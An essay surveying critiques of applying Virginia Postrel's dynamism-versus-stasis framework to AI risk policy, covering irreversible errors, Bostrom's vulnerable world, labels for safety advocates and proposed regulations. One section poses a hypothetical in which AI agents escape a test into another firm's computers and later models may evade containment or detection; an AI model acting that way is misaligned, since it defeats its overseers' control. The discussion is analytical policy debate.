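# Criticisms of applying Virginia Postrel's dynamism and stasis to AI risk

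## Postrel's distinction and how it entered the AI debate

In *The Future and Its Enemies* (1998), the American journalist Virginia Postrel contrasted two outlooks on the future, dynamism and stasis. Dynamists trust people to improve things through open-ended trial and error, while stasists want someone to control or stop change. Postrel was writing about trade, immigration and the early internet. In the 2020s, writers on technology policy applied her distinction to artificial intelligence (AI) to explain the dispute between people who want the technology to develop freely and the AI safety community. That community consists of researchers and campaigners who fear that advanced AI could do catastrophic harm, including causing human extinction.

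Critics of that move make three main objections. They point out that trial and error doesn't help when nobody can undo the error. They deny that "stasist" fairly describes most safety advocates. And they doubt that dynamism, which presumes many independent experimenters, suits an industry where a handful of companies build the most capable models. Few of these critics mention Postrel. Most are answering the broader case for trial and error, of which hers is one version.

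### Two outlooks, and two kinds of stasist

Early in the book, Postrel defines stasis as "a regulated, engineered world" and dynamism as "a world of constant creation, discovery, and competition" (quoted in the newsletter Knowledge Problem, *Progress and Its Enemies*). Stasists value stability and control and think progress needs a central blueprint, while dynamists value learning and expect progress to come from many places at once. In *The libertarian prophet of the abundance movement, with Virginia Postrel*, she told Geoff Kabaservice (2025) that dynamism is a form of liberalism that puts learning at its centre, where other liberals put justice or freedom.

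Each camp includes people from both the left and the right. Postrel opens the first chapter with a 1995 edition of Crossfire, CNN's debate programme, which cast Jeremy Rifkin, a left-wing campaigner against new technologies, as the opponent of the conservative Pat Buchanan. The two agreed throughout. Both were gloomy about the high-tech economy and wanted the government to bring back an older world of work.

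Postrel sorts stasists into reactionaries, whose central value is stability, and technocrats, whose central value is control. A reactionary wants to reverse change and then hold things in place. Her examples include Buchanan and the economist E. F. Schumacher, who wrote that permanence was the central concept of wisdom. A technocrat accepts progress as long as it follows a plan. To show how normal such planning once seemed, she reprints a 1974 news report on the Nixon administration's preparations for petrol rationing. Federal officials expected to allow drivers at most 41 gallons a month, or 37 if they lived in cities with fair public transport and 33 if it was good.

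Some critics call AI safety advocates anti-technology, which would make them reactionaries in Postrel's scheme. The more serious charge is that they are technocrats, who welcome AI but want a central authority to decide who may build it and how. Postrel told Aaron Ross Powell in *Can Liberalism Make Peace Between the Future and Its Enemies?* (2022) that many people see technocracy as common sense, a matter of prohibiting what is dangerous and subsidising what is good.

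Postrel also added the technocrats later. Her first sketch of the idea, in the Washington Post in April 1990, had only stasis and dynamism. She told Kabaservice that the "abundance" movement, which wants more housing and energy, would have counted as dynamist under that version. Under the book's version, she classes Ezra Klein, one of the movement's best-known writers, as a technocrat. So a group that likes technology and also wants to plan it can count as dynamist or technocratic, depending on the version used.

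Postrel acknowledges that her two categories are a simplification. They are "the map, not the landscape", she told Powell, and most people hold some of each view. The same person may want looser rules for housebuilding and tight ones for medicines. She also rejects the idea, common among the book's reviewers, that a dynamist approves of all change. Her use of the term differs from that of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, whose "American dynamism" mostly means new technology for national security and law enforcement.

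### Why trial and error is supposed to work

Postrel's argument starts from a point made by the economist Friedrich Hayek. People's knowledge of their own work, tastes and circumstances is scattered among millions of them, and much of it is hard to put into words, so no authority can collect it. In *The Bonds of Life*, an essay for Reason, the libertarian magazine she used to edit, Postrel uses the example of the hairdresser Vidal Sassoon. He moved to New York in 1966 and found that the state licensing test required finger waving and reverse pincurls, techniques he thought had died out with silent films and that his own cuts had been designed to replace. The officials believed their test was perfectly sensible. Sassoon and his customers knew it wasn't, but the officials had no way to learn this from inside the licensing system.

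If nobody knows in advance which idea is best, it helps to have many people trying different ones. In *Celebrating Progress and Combating Complacency*, Postrel gave Jon Hersey an example of the opposite approach, the French dye industry under Louis XIV's finance minister, Colbert. His government sponsored research into better dyes but also told dyers which methods they had to use. Postrel remarked that a dyer who must follow the approved method can hardly experiment with a better one.

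Many of the new ideas will be bad, which is tolerable if the faults are discovered and the damage stays small. Postrel likes the engineer Henry Petroski's phrase "form follows failure", by which he meant that as soon as people have a thing, they notice what is wrong with it and want to fix it. She adds that when a system consists of many small parts, people can adjust one of them without risking everything on the result. Criticism and competition then lead others to copy what works and stop backing what doesn't.

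The fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, went through the whole sequence, in an example Postrel takes from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom. In the 1970s overfishing threatened the local stocks, and the fishers were fighting, sometimes violently. Members of the fishing cooperative experimented for more than a decade before settling on a rota. It gives each boat two turns at each site over the year and spaces the sites so that no one blocks a neighbour's nets. A crew that jumps the queue will meet the crew whose turn it is, so the rota more or less enforces itself. Ostrom thought that central officials could not have devised it without sending staff to fish there for a long time.

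The method needs four conditions, all of which were present in this case. A bad rota did not destroy the fishery, so the cooperative could try another. The fishers could see the results, and they had more than ten years to experiment. Many independent actors, both members and other fisheries, could offer rival proposals.

Postrel states some of these conditions outright. She told Brink Lindsey (2024), in *Rethinking our vision for the future, with Virginia Postrel*, that she sympathises with people who want to build things without being told they can't, as long as price signals, people's preferences and feedback are all present. In the Reason essay, she accepts that a company may impose rigid rules on itself, provided it has competitors. She says much less about time, and she mostly assumes that errors are survivable.

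Postrel's examples involve errors that people could survive. In Habitat, an online world of the 1980s, players found one machine that sold dolls for 75 tokens and another that bought them for 100. They used the profits to trade more expensive goods and increased the world's money supply fivefold overnight. The designers learned that they had less control than they had thought, but only play money was at stake. The harshest case she discussed with Powell was that of the Luddites, hand weavers who lost their work to power looms at a time when losing work could mean that one's children starved. Postrel calls the transition painful but would still have let it go ahead, because the weavers' descendants ended up far better off. This reasoning assumes that there will be descendants to benefit. Critics who turn to AI dispute the assumption that errors are survivable, and also the assumption that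 there are many independent actors.

### The five dynamist rules

None of this means doing without rules. Postrel wants rules that change slowly, work predictably and leave the outcome open. She contrasts them with a list her seven-year-old niece once recited to her, which included looking both ways before crossing the street and never eating old mayonnaise. As advice, which people apply with discretion, she finds such a list sensible. Her complaint is that most public debate is about turning detailed prescriptions of this sort into compulsory law with no exceptions. Good rules, in her account, share five features:

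1. **They let people act on their own knowledge.** Individuals and groups decide for themselves, because they know their circumstances better than a regulator can. The New York hairdressing test fails here.
2. **They apply to simple, generic units that people can combine in many ways.** A shipping container will take chainsaws or Barbie dolls. The internet's basic protocols likewise move packets of data whatever is in them, which allowed later inventors to use the network in ways its designers had never imagined.
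3. **They permit commitments that are credible, understandable, lasting and enforceable.** Contracts are the plainest case, and Postrel also mentions marriage and putting down roots in a town. People can plan when they know that others will keep their word.
4. **They protect criticism, competition and feedback.** Without critics and rivals, mistakes go unnoticed or nobody has a reason to correct them.
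5. **They provide a framework within which people can set up narrower, competing sets of rules.** Turkish national law let cooperatives such as Alanya's make their own arrangements. The narrower rules may be strict, but people need a way to leave.

### From the book to AI policy

Adam Thierer, a libertarian policy analyst, had admired Postrel's *The Future & Its Enemies* (1998) for years before he drew on it to write about AI. The book's web page quotes him from August 2013 calling the digital economy a manifestation of her "dynamist ethos". In May 2022 he published *The Proper Governance Default for AI* on the blog Technology Liberation Front. The post discusses what the law should presume about a new AI product before anyone knows how it will turn out. Under the precautionary principle, developers must first show that the product will do no harm. Under what Thierer calls the proactionary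 principle, or permissionless innovation, they may go ahead, and the law deals with harm afterwards through lawsuits, product recalls and consumer protection.

Thierer wants the permissive default for most AI. He argues that precaution interrupts the process by which developers learn from mistakes and release something better. He adds that it can miss real dangers, since some faults appear only in use and regulators will not have anticipated them. He expects most AI failures to be mundane and notes that developers revise their systems all the time. Here he quotes Postrel, who calls mistakes "the correctable by-products of experimentation", alongside the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, an earlier defender of trial and error.

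Thierer makes an exception to his default, keeping the strictest controls for harms that are "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic" or directly threatening to life and limb. He thinks that autonomous weapons already qualify, and that some police uses of algorithmic profiling may. His wording leaves it unclear whether a harm must have all of these features or only one. This matters for AI risk because human extinction would be irreversible and catastrophic, but the two sides disagree about whether it is probable or immediate.

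Thierer also recommended the book to Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who sat on OpenAI's board when it dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023. She wrote about it on 12 May 2025 in *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong* (Toner, 2025), prompted by the public fighting over AI safety in 2023 and 2024. She thought critics kept mischaracterizing safety advocates in those fights. They called the advocates anti-technology, but the ones she knew were early adopters and enthusiasts for the industrial revolution. Critics also called them "safetyists" who could not bear any risk, but many of them liked to reason about long-shot bets with huge payoffs. Postrel's distinction seemed to her to better explain what bothered the critics.

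Toner argues that some of the policies the AI safety community has promoted, such as licences for training the most capable models, are stasist because they put stability and control ahead of exploration and decentralised adaptation. She does not think AI safety is stasist by nature, however, and she also argues that advanced AI itself threatens a dynamic future. People could use it to seize power and keep it, AI systems could take over, or humans could gradually give up the ability to steer events. Rejecting the proposed policies would not remove these dangers, and Toner admits that she has no solutions of her own. Both she and Thierer draw on Postrel's book, but Thierer treats dynamism mainly as a reason to restrain regulators, while Toner also sees it as a reason to worry about where AI is heading.

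### Postrel's own remarks on AI

Postrel has written and talked about AI several times, nearly always in relation to work and creativity. She recounts in *Dynamist Blog* that in March 2023 she asked the new version of ChatGPT for a column in her style on Joe Biden's aviator sunglasses, and got a passable but generic one that did not sound like her. A year later she told Lindsey that AI was likely to make many white-collar jobs obsolete, and gave writing press releases as an example. In *AI Slop and Human Play*, from September 2025, she predicted that software would come to filter out badly made AI content much as it does spam. She was cheerful about what AI tools let people with deep knowledge of a subject but little programming skill build for themselves, but she also wrote that nobody has a right to be paid for routine brain work.

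Postrel's fullest recent comments on AI are in *Everyday ambition, everyday abundance, with Virginia Postrel*, a podcast with Lindsey (2026) dated 5 August 2026. She expected AI's effects on work to come slowly and to be complicated, with some white-collar jobs giving way to work in which a person's physical presence matters. She expected winners and losers, and declined to say that the gains would all go one way. When Lindsey asked about American pessimism over AI, she attributed it to the fear of unemployment and of being unable to pay the mortgage or the children's tuition. Lindsey used the word "existential" for the fear that people with a guaranteed income and no jobs would turn into "demotivated zombies".

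Postrel did not discuss human extinction or the loss of control over AI in that podcast, or in her interviews with Lindsey in 2024 and Kabaservice in 2025. The posts about AI listed in her *Virginia's Newsletter* between April 2025 and February 2026 concern slop and AI-written scam emails. A search found no statement by her on extinction risk elsewhere. Her readers have applied dynamism to that risk, and it is unknown whether she would accept an exception like Thierer's for irreversible harm.

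## Whether trial and error works when an error cannot be undone

Postrel mostly assumes that people survive their mistakes. Aaron Wildavsky, the political scientist whom Thierer quotes alongside her, defended trial and error even for nuclear power, where mistakes can be very large. He also recognized that some errors leave no chance to recover, and he made some allowance for them.

### Wildavsky and the missing second chance

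In *Trial Without Error*, a letter to American Scientist, Wildavsky (1979) attacked the demand that a technology be guaranteed against error before anyone tries it. The letter came days after a reactor overheated at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. He wrote that people who must know how a thing will turn out before they do it can do nothing new, and that the steam engine would have failed such a test. In his view, first models are rarely reliable, but without them engineers have nothing to learn from when they build the second generation.

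Wildavsky also thought that too much prevention makes people less safe. People can imagine far more harms than ever happen, so guarding against all of them is very expensive. Small organisations cannot afford it, and large ones take over. When something unexpected goes wrong, everyone then responds in the same way, probably late, and has already spent the resources needed for recovery. Wildavsky called the ability to recover "resilience" and contrasted it with "anticipation", which means preventing harms. For energy, he wanted a variety of sources so that the failure of one would not matter much.

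In the letter, Wildavsky recommends guarding against the likeliest or most dangerous evils and dealing with the rest as they come. A year earlier, in *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) had considered a society so precarious that the slightest error could spread and cause catastrophe. They wrote that people there would need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover. Wildavsky's theory therefore already included an exception for irreversible errors, but he disputed how often it applies.

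The same exception came up on the Progress Forum, a discussion site for people who study and promote technological progress. In *Draft for comment*, Jason Crawford posted an essay describing safety as a part of progress. He observed that people have mostly improved safety after accidents, and argued that they need to anticipate more as their technology grows more powerful. Thierer replied by recommending Wildavsky's books and quoted a passage warning that a society that runs fewer trials will also leave its existing hazards in place. Crawford largely agreed, but wrote that with an existential risk "there is literally no way to learn or recover from mistakes".

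Neither man mentioned Postrel, but the reservation applies to her method too. Crawford does not oppose that method, and he writes in his essay that any ban on research should be narrow or temporary. He also admits that foresight has limits, since nobody guessed at first that X-rays, which people cannot see or feel, might be dangerous.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had made Crawford's point in 2002, in *Existential Risks*. He defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Humanity learned to handle fires, epidemics, industrial accidents and even world wars by going through them repeatedly, which is impossible with extinction. Bostrom concluded that the reactive approach of seeing what happens, limiting the damage and learning from it does not work for existential risks. People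 would have to act on foresight and accept the sacrifices involved, even for precautions that turn out to have been unnecessary. One of his examples was a superintelligent machine that is told to solve a mathematical problem, turns the solar system into a giant calculator and kills the person who asked.

### How the odds compound

To illustrate the disagreement with invented figures, suppose a society makes one big technological trial a year, each with a 1% chance of destroying it. Its chance of surviving fifty trials is 0.99 to the power of 50, or about 61%. The gains from successful trials, however large, do not improve this chance unless people use them to make later trials safer.

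A dynamist can answer that standing still is dangerous too. If a society that tries nothing new faces a background risk of 0.5% a year, its chance of lasting fifty years is about 78%. That is higher than the experimenters' 61%, but if the two rates were swapped, the experimenters would have the better chance. The comparison also understates the experimenters' risk, because they face the background risk too. The table, which is purely illustrative, includes that risk and then accounts for learning.

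| What the society does | Yearly risk from trials | Yearly background risk | Chance of surviving fifty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes trials in an otherwise safe world | 1% | none | 61% |
| Stands still | none | 0.5% | 78% |
| Makes trials and learns nothing | 1% | 0.5% | 47% |
| Learns to make trials safer | 1%, falling by a tenth each year | 0.5% | 70% |
| Learns to reduce both risks | 1%, falling by a tenth each year | 0.5%, falling by a tenth each year | 86% |

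If survival is all that counts, safer trials are not enough to make trial and error better than stasis. The trials also have to remove dangers that people would otherwise go on living with. Wildavsky expected them to do this, and medicine offers plenty of examples. It is much harder to say whether AI development would remove threats to the whole species.

The background rate also matters. Natural causes cannot account for a rate as high as 0.5% a year, which compounds to about 39% a century. *Managing existential risks from Emerging Technologies* points out that humanity would have been unlikely to last this long if natural causes had even a 1 in 500 chance of ending it each century. A background risk as high as the one in the table would have to come mainly from things people have already made, such as nuclear weapons. A dynamist who relies on such a figure therefore admits that some earlier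 trials left the world more dangerous.

### Black balls and the price of control

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. He asked readers to imagine that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Bostrom thinks humanity was lucky that nuclear bombs turned out to be harder to make, which physicists in the 1930s could not have known in advance.

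Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world's political order changes a great deal. At present, states cannot reliably stop every individual from committing a terrible act, the world has no dependable way of solving its worst coordination problems, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. He defines devastation as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Survivors could learn from a disaster of that size, so the hypothesis covers much more than the existential risks in his earlier paper.

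If anybody can make the weapon at home, punishing offenders afterwards is useless, so the police must catch every one of them beforehand. Bostrom concluded that a general ability to handle such inventions would require "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". He described a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones, and software analyzes the recordings and alerts officers to anything suspicious. He calculated that monitoring the whole world would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. Governments might have to build the system before anyone invented such a weapon, because the warning could be as short as a few hours.

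Bostrom gave no overall verdict on whether the world should do this. He left open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thought it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He listed ways a world government could go wrong, and noted that narrower measures, such as background checks in some biology laboratories, would partly protect against some black balls.

Toner does connect this paper with Postrel. Toner calls it probably her least favourite paper on existential risk and finds it hard to imagine anything more stasist than worldwide surveillance. When people ask her what the alternative is, she has three answers:

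- If black balls are real, humanity is probably doomed anyway.
- People in AI safety fixate on solutions to black balls and seem not to care how bad those solutions would be in a world without any.
- There may be some purely black balls, but there are probably many dark grey ones whose danger depends on how society handles them, and it would be a mistake to treat all of those as black.

Her first answer gives no reason to prefer dynamism, because if it is right, nothing helps much. The second is a fair complaint about drawbacks, but its importance depends on how likely a black ball is. I see no such weakness in the third.

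The physicist Michael Nielsen (2024) explains in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* that the danger of a technology often depends on its surroundings. A pathogen that kills one population may do nothing to an immune one, and long-range missiles are less dangerous if somebody builds a working shield first. But he also thinks that some inventions might be extremely hard to defend against in any surroundings, and that people could then protect themselves only by not developing them.

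Thierer (2023) answers Bostrom in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, a report for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. He quotes Bostrom's claim that trial and error cannot deal with existential risks, but mostly criticises the proposed remedies rather than the claim itself. He doubts that rival powers would obey a global ban on developing AI and warns that trying to enforce one could create hostility between nations. He adds that controls could deprive people of technologies that would reduce other risks. He repeats his exception for autonomous weapons but regards superintelligence as a far more open-ended problem, because computer code is much harder to track than a drone.

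In an essay for the Effective Altruism Forum, Maxwell Tabarrok argues that Bostrom's surveillance state would itself be an existential risk. To prevent every dangerous invention, it would have to stay in power, which would give it reasons to crush dissent and to block harmless inventions that might strengthen its rivals. It would also want powerful weapons and AI for its own use. Tabarrok adds that nothing in Bostrom's paper ensures that such a government would keep working to reduce risk once it had the power to do so.

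This is a strong objection to the panopticon, and it uses Bostrom's own standard, since a permanent tyranny would also be an error that nobody could undo. It does much less to show that experimenting is safe. For that, Tabarrok argues that if dangerous technologies usually have antidotes, faster progress shortens the time between a danger and its antidote. One reader objected that people must deploy an antidote as well as discover it. Somebody needs to release an engineered virus only once, while a vaccine has to reach people everywhere.

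### The argument from speed

In *The Fragility of Naive Dynamism*, a response to Toner, David Manheim raises a problem that would remain even if no single invention could destroy the world. Postrel's rules call for lasting commitments and competing sets of narrower rules, both of which take time to develop. People learn to cooperate when they deal with each other repeatedly under stable rules, because they can find out who keeps promises and what happens to those who don't. If technology keeps changing what each side can gain or lose, they may not even know whether they still face the same situation.

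The fishers of Alanya needed more than a decade to settle their rota, during which the sea and their boats changed little. Manheim doubts that people will have that long with AI. He draws on *Future Shock* (1970), in which Alvin Toffler argued that change can come too fast for people and institutions to absorb. He also compares technology to evolution, where mutation is useful but the best mutation rate falls as organisms become more complex.

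Manheim replaces Bostrom's urn metaphor with a landscape that many people are exploring at once. Most new technologies barely change the route, but a few open up very different paths, and some lead to fixed points where dynamism ends, such as extinction or a perpetual dictatorship. Freedom for AI companies can therefore conflict with dynamism in the rest of society if the companies move everyone towards such a point before others have time to respond.

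Manheim's objection is awkward for dynamists because it uses Postrel's own conditions, but it does not favour technocrats either. He notes that Toffler expected technocracy to fail for the same reason, since planners also need the world to stay stable for a while. Manheim ends by asking for a collective decision about whether to build smarter-than-human AI, and for norms of caution about some kinds of acceleration. He describes these as directions, not a solution.

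### What survivable failures can teach

The remaining defence of trial and error is that AI developers need not get everything right the first time. *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research* (Bailey, 2023), an article for Reason, argued that OpenAI was already learning by iteration. It quoted Sam Altman's plan to release less powerful versions first, to have fewer situations with only "one shot to get it right". Bailey thought the alternative required more foresight than humans have. He cited Bertrand Russell, who in 1963 put the odds against human survival to the end of the century at about three to one.

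Failed predictions of extinction are weak evidence, since nobody would survive to record a correct one. Altman's plan is a better argument, and it works if weaker systems fail in ways similar enough to stronger ones for developers to correct the cause in time. Bailey was writing about GPT-4, which mostly answered prompts. A hypothetical case in which AI systems act without prompts is a harder test.

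Suppose a company is testing a group of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, and the agents break out of the test and into another firm's computers. They do little damage, and the company responds by pausing some of its training, cutting the agents off from the internet and giving its staff a quick way to halt them.

Much of this would support Bailey. People noticed the failure, and the company changed its practice while it still could. Even a second escape some months later would not count much against trial and error, since first attempts are expected to fall short. But the new precautions only contain the agents, and a more capable model might get around them. The company can test the precautions only against the models it has.

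The company could also train its models not to attempt another escape, but it would not know whether the training would still work on a stronger model in a new situation. Bailey himself quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who argued that future AIs may fail in new ways and that it is too early to design controls for them. If they do fail in new ways, developers will learn only part of what they need to know from the mistakes of today's systems.

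People also have to act on what they learn. Crawford recalls that Alexander Fleming predicted antibiotic resistance early on, but doctors still massively overprescribed them. Bostrom points out that the superpowers feared nuclear war throughout the Cold War, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament.

Developers can learn from failures they survive, but the lessons may not cover the failure they most need to avoid. In the table's terms, the risk from each trial probably falls, though nobody knows whether by a tenth a year or hardly at all. Counting incidents will not settle this, because a decline could mean that the models have become safer or that they have become better at avoiding detection.

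## Whether "stasist" describes AI safety advocates

Many people who want to restrict AI are keen on most other technology. They may want cities to allow much more housing and regulators to approve nuclear plants and new medicines faster, and still want AI companies to slow down. Postrel's terms describe a general outlook on the future. Someone who takes the dynamist side on nearly everything, but not on AI or engineered viruses, looks like a dynamist with exceptions, so calling that person a stasist misdescribes most of their views.

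### Dynamists with an exception

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz fits this description well. He thinks AI could kill everyone, yet in 2023 he wrote that if one dial controlled all progress, including AI, he would turn it up as far as it was likely to go, because he thought people in a richer, less quarrelsome society would make better decisions, including about AI. He would much rather have several dials, so that people could build houses and solar panels quickly while holding back on a few dangerous things.

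In *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It’s a Constructive Dialogue!* (2024), an email exchange with Jason Crawford, Clara Collier, who edits the magazine Asterisk, similarly describes many effective altruists as "temporarily embarrassed techno-optimists" at heart. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and it has close ties to AI safety. Collier admits that effective altruists are worriers but says they worry mostly about AI models and gene synthesis.

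This supports Toner's objection to the words "anti-technology" and "risk-averse". The taste for long-shot bets that she mentions comes from reasoning about expected value, which is a bet's possible payoff multiplied by the chance of getting it. People who reason this way will back a start-up that will probably fail, since they can lose only their stake. They will also spend a lot to avoid a small chance of extinction. Both choices follow from the same reasoning, so a general aversion to risk can't explain their views on AI.

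Manheim, in his reply to Toner, gives a reason for treating AI differently from housing, ports or power stations. People already understand how building more of those changes society and can largely predict the results, but a technology such as advanced AI may change many things at once in ways nobody can foresee. He complains that Postrel's framing can hide this difference, and with it the reason some people who are libertarian on most issues become stasists on AI policy.

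It is hard to say in advance which technologies belong on which side. Manheim's favourite example of an unexpected effect is the car, which he says indirectly led to the sexual revolution by letting young people get out of their neighbours' sight. Few people in 1900 would have predicted this. A dynamist may also object to the distinction. Postrel's praise for the internet's protocols shows that she values the unpredictability that worries Manheim. He could reply that he wants extreme caution in only a few areas, such as nuclear and biological weapons and smarter-than-human AI, where a bad surprise would do far more harm than a change in courtship.

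AI is also a very large exception. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth. He also argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, though he expects progress to seem fast even so. If much of the coming progress in medicine depends on AI, slowing AI would probably slow medicine too. A person can therefore sincerely favour faster progress everywhere else and still support a policy that delays a good deal of it.

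### Why critics use the broad label

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made no exceptions in "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (October 2023). Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) quotes his list of names that he says a sixty-year campaign "against technology and against life" has used. The list includes "existential risk", "sustainability", "tech ethics", "risk management" and "de-growth". Although the passage does not use the word "stasist", it groups people who want to restrict one technology with people who want the whole economy to shrink, which is a caricature of Mowshowitz and Collier.

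Earlier that year, Mowshowitz had suggested an explanation for such writing after reading arguments about AI from Andreessen and the economist Tyler Cowen that he considered surprisingly poor. He guessed that they thought public debate could not handle nuance, so all of a society's decisions about what to permit, from houses to AI, amounted to setting a single "Dial of Progress". On this view, anyone who warned about extinction was in practice helping to turn the dial down everywhere, even if they wanted to restrict only AI. The best policy might be progress in general with a narrow exception for AI, but people who believed in the dial would expect any attempt at it to produce broad restrictions that missed the real danger.

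His main evidence is an exchange from March 2020, at the start of the Covid pandemic. The economist Robin Hanson had proposed letting small groups choose to be infected under controlled conditions and then isolate. Cowen answered that governments could send the public only very blunt messages, so the proposal would amount in practice to a weak lockdown. Mowshowitz accepts that there is a lot of truth in this, but notes that advice on masks and on meeting outdoors became more sensible over time because some people kept insisting on the details.

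If Mowshowitz is right about these writers, evidence that safety advocates love technology will not persuade them, because they object to the effects of the advocates' warnings. Collier gives these writers some support. She calls the overregulation of American nuclear power a terrible mistake and traces it to reasonable fears about nuclear weapons and fallout that spread to power stations. She can easily imagine the AI safety community making the same kind of mistake. But her example shows only that a warning can have effects that the people who gave it did not want. That is a reason to examine the particular restrictions safety advocates propose, but it doesn't justify attributing to them a hostility to technology that they do not feel.

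### Toner's case against some of the policies

The dynamists' best reply is to stop calling AI safety advocates stasists and argue only that their policies are stasist. The advocates' enthusiasm for technology doesn't rebut that argument, because Postrel's technocrats, whom she classes as stasists, also like progress.

Toner aims her criticism mainly at policies and denies that AI safety is "inherently stasist", though she adds that the community can have a stasist "vibe". Besides Bostrom's worldwide surveillance, she gives four examples:

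- **Few AI projects.** Many people in AI safety assumed for a long time that it would be better to have fewer leading projects, perhaps only one, because a small number could coordinate more easily.
- **Nonproliferation.** Some efforts to prevent misuse concentrate on keeping dangerous AI out of most people's hands.
- **Licensing.** In 2023 there was a short-lived push to make developers obtain a licence before training the most capable models.
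- **"Theories of victory".** Some advocates ask each other what final state of the world would count as success and then work backwards from it. Most of the answers Toner has heard involve a single project building human-level AI, and they leave what happens afterwards for later.

The evidence for these claims is uneven. Toner relies largely on her own long experience of the community, which outsiders cannot easily check. Licensing is the most concrete case, but *Frontier AI Regulation*, the paper that introduced the idea, had offered it as one option among several. Toner recalls that people concerned with existential risk nevertheless treated it as their standard recommendation for months. In August 2023 she helped run two workshops on how licensing might work, and the participants concluded that it was not feasible, at least at that time. She thinks working backwards from a goal is fine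 as strategy, and objects to theories of victory only when people fix on one outcome.

She also reports that more members of the community now count the concentration of power among the existential risks from AI, and she credits Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, with advancing that view. *Safe Stasis Fallacy*, a short forum post from within the community, criticises the belief among some effective altruists that society will stay as it is if technology does. The antinuclear movement, for example, did not campaign for coal, but people burned coal instead. The post leaves open whether to shut down AI development, since both stopping and continuing carry risks.

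Despite his objections, Manheim grants most of the points Toner's argument depends on. He agrees that there are arguments for stasis within AI safety, names Bostrom's as the most notable, and says she was right to pick dynamism and stasis as a key dimension of the dispute. He doubts that people can use this dimension alone to decide which kinds of change to welcome. His position is still fairly close to Toner's, and both are far from Andreessen's list.

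### Where two pro-technology movements part

Collier and Crawford are a useful check on the label "stasist" because both like technology but disagree about how to govern it. Crawford speaks for the progress movement, which wants faster scientific, technological and economic advance. Collier and Crawford are both enthusiastic about far-UVC, a germicidal light that might stop airborne diseases. Effective altruists value it mainly as a defence against engineered pandemics, whereas Collier correctly guessed that the progress movement would like it for reducing ordinary coughs and colds. Both also think people can steer technology to some extent, and Crawford says outright that there is no single dial of progress.

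Crawford supports testing AI models thoroughly before release, monitoring them afterwards and planning how to handle more capable ones. He compares METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, to Underwriters Laboratories, whose engineers began devising tests for electrical parts and building materials in the late nineteenth century and helped make fires much rarer. But he opposes any new agency whose approval AI systems would need before release, and any licensing of chips, computing clusters or training runs. Collier takes no fixed position on these measures and wants to judge each proposal by the size of the risk. She thinks competent regulators can be good for an industry, as in aviation.

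Crawford considers effective altruism "often technocratic", meaning that its members tend to think educated elites should run things. He also warns that effective altruists may become neo-Luddites "in practice and in effect", whatever they feel. These are different charges in Postrel's terms, since a technocrat wants to manage change and a Luddite wants to stop it. The second charge depends on Crawford's prediction that officials whose job is to make sure that AI is "proven safe" may never approve anything. Someone who expects those officials to behave like aviation regulators would disagree.

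### Putting policies through Postrel's rules

Postrel's five rules can be used to judge policies without guessing at anyone's motives, and Toner applies them to a few. She says transparency fits the first, third and fourth rules, because it gives people information to act on, helps companies make commitments and makes criticism easier. Third-party audits fit the third, because an auditor can check whether a company keeps its promises, and perhaps the fifth, because they provide a framework within which more specific standards can develop. She thinks open-weight models fit the first and fourth, though she would add some precautionary friction to the release of the most capable ones.

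Toner calls licensing stasist but does not check it against each of the rules, and she wrote before Amodei set out his ideas for legislation in November 2026. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a halt or pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but wants companies to slow down. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes Amodei's proposals. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test the models, and the government could block a release or even a training run. Evaluators inside each company would have roughly the same access as an employee.

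The other two principles concern speed. Amodei wants a limit that prevents full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI without human involvement. One way would be to require a waiting period before a company could use a much more capable model to help build the next one. He also wants legislation to moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The first row of the table below covers licensing, and the others cover Amodei's proposals. The ratings are judgments about brief proposals and are not Toner's. Much would depend on how legislators wrote the law.

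| Policy | 1. Own knowledge | 2. Generic units | 3. Commitments | 4. Criticism and competition | 5. Competing sets of rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence to train a frontier model | Fails | Fails | Partly | Fails | Fails |
| Risk assessments and incident reports | Passes | Passes | Passes | Partly | Passes |
| Mandatory testing, with power to block | Fails | Fails | Partly | Partly | Partly |
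| Embedded evaluators | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Partly |
| Waiting period | Fails | Passes | Passes | Partly | Fails |
| Industry-wide pacing | Fails | Unclear | Unclear | Fails | Fails |

Licensing does worst among the measures with settled outlines. A developer with an unfamiliar idea would have to persuade officials before trying it. The officials would judge each case separately, and the developer could not apply to a rival licensor. Licensing might still help with commitments if the licence held companies to their safety promises.

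Risk assessments rate well because companies still make their own decisions. They rate only "partly" on criticism because, in Stanton's account, some sensitive information would go to evaluators or regulators, and outside critics might never see it.

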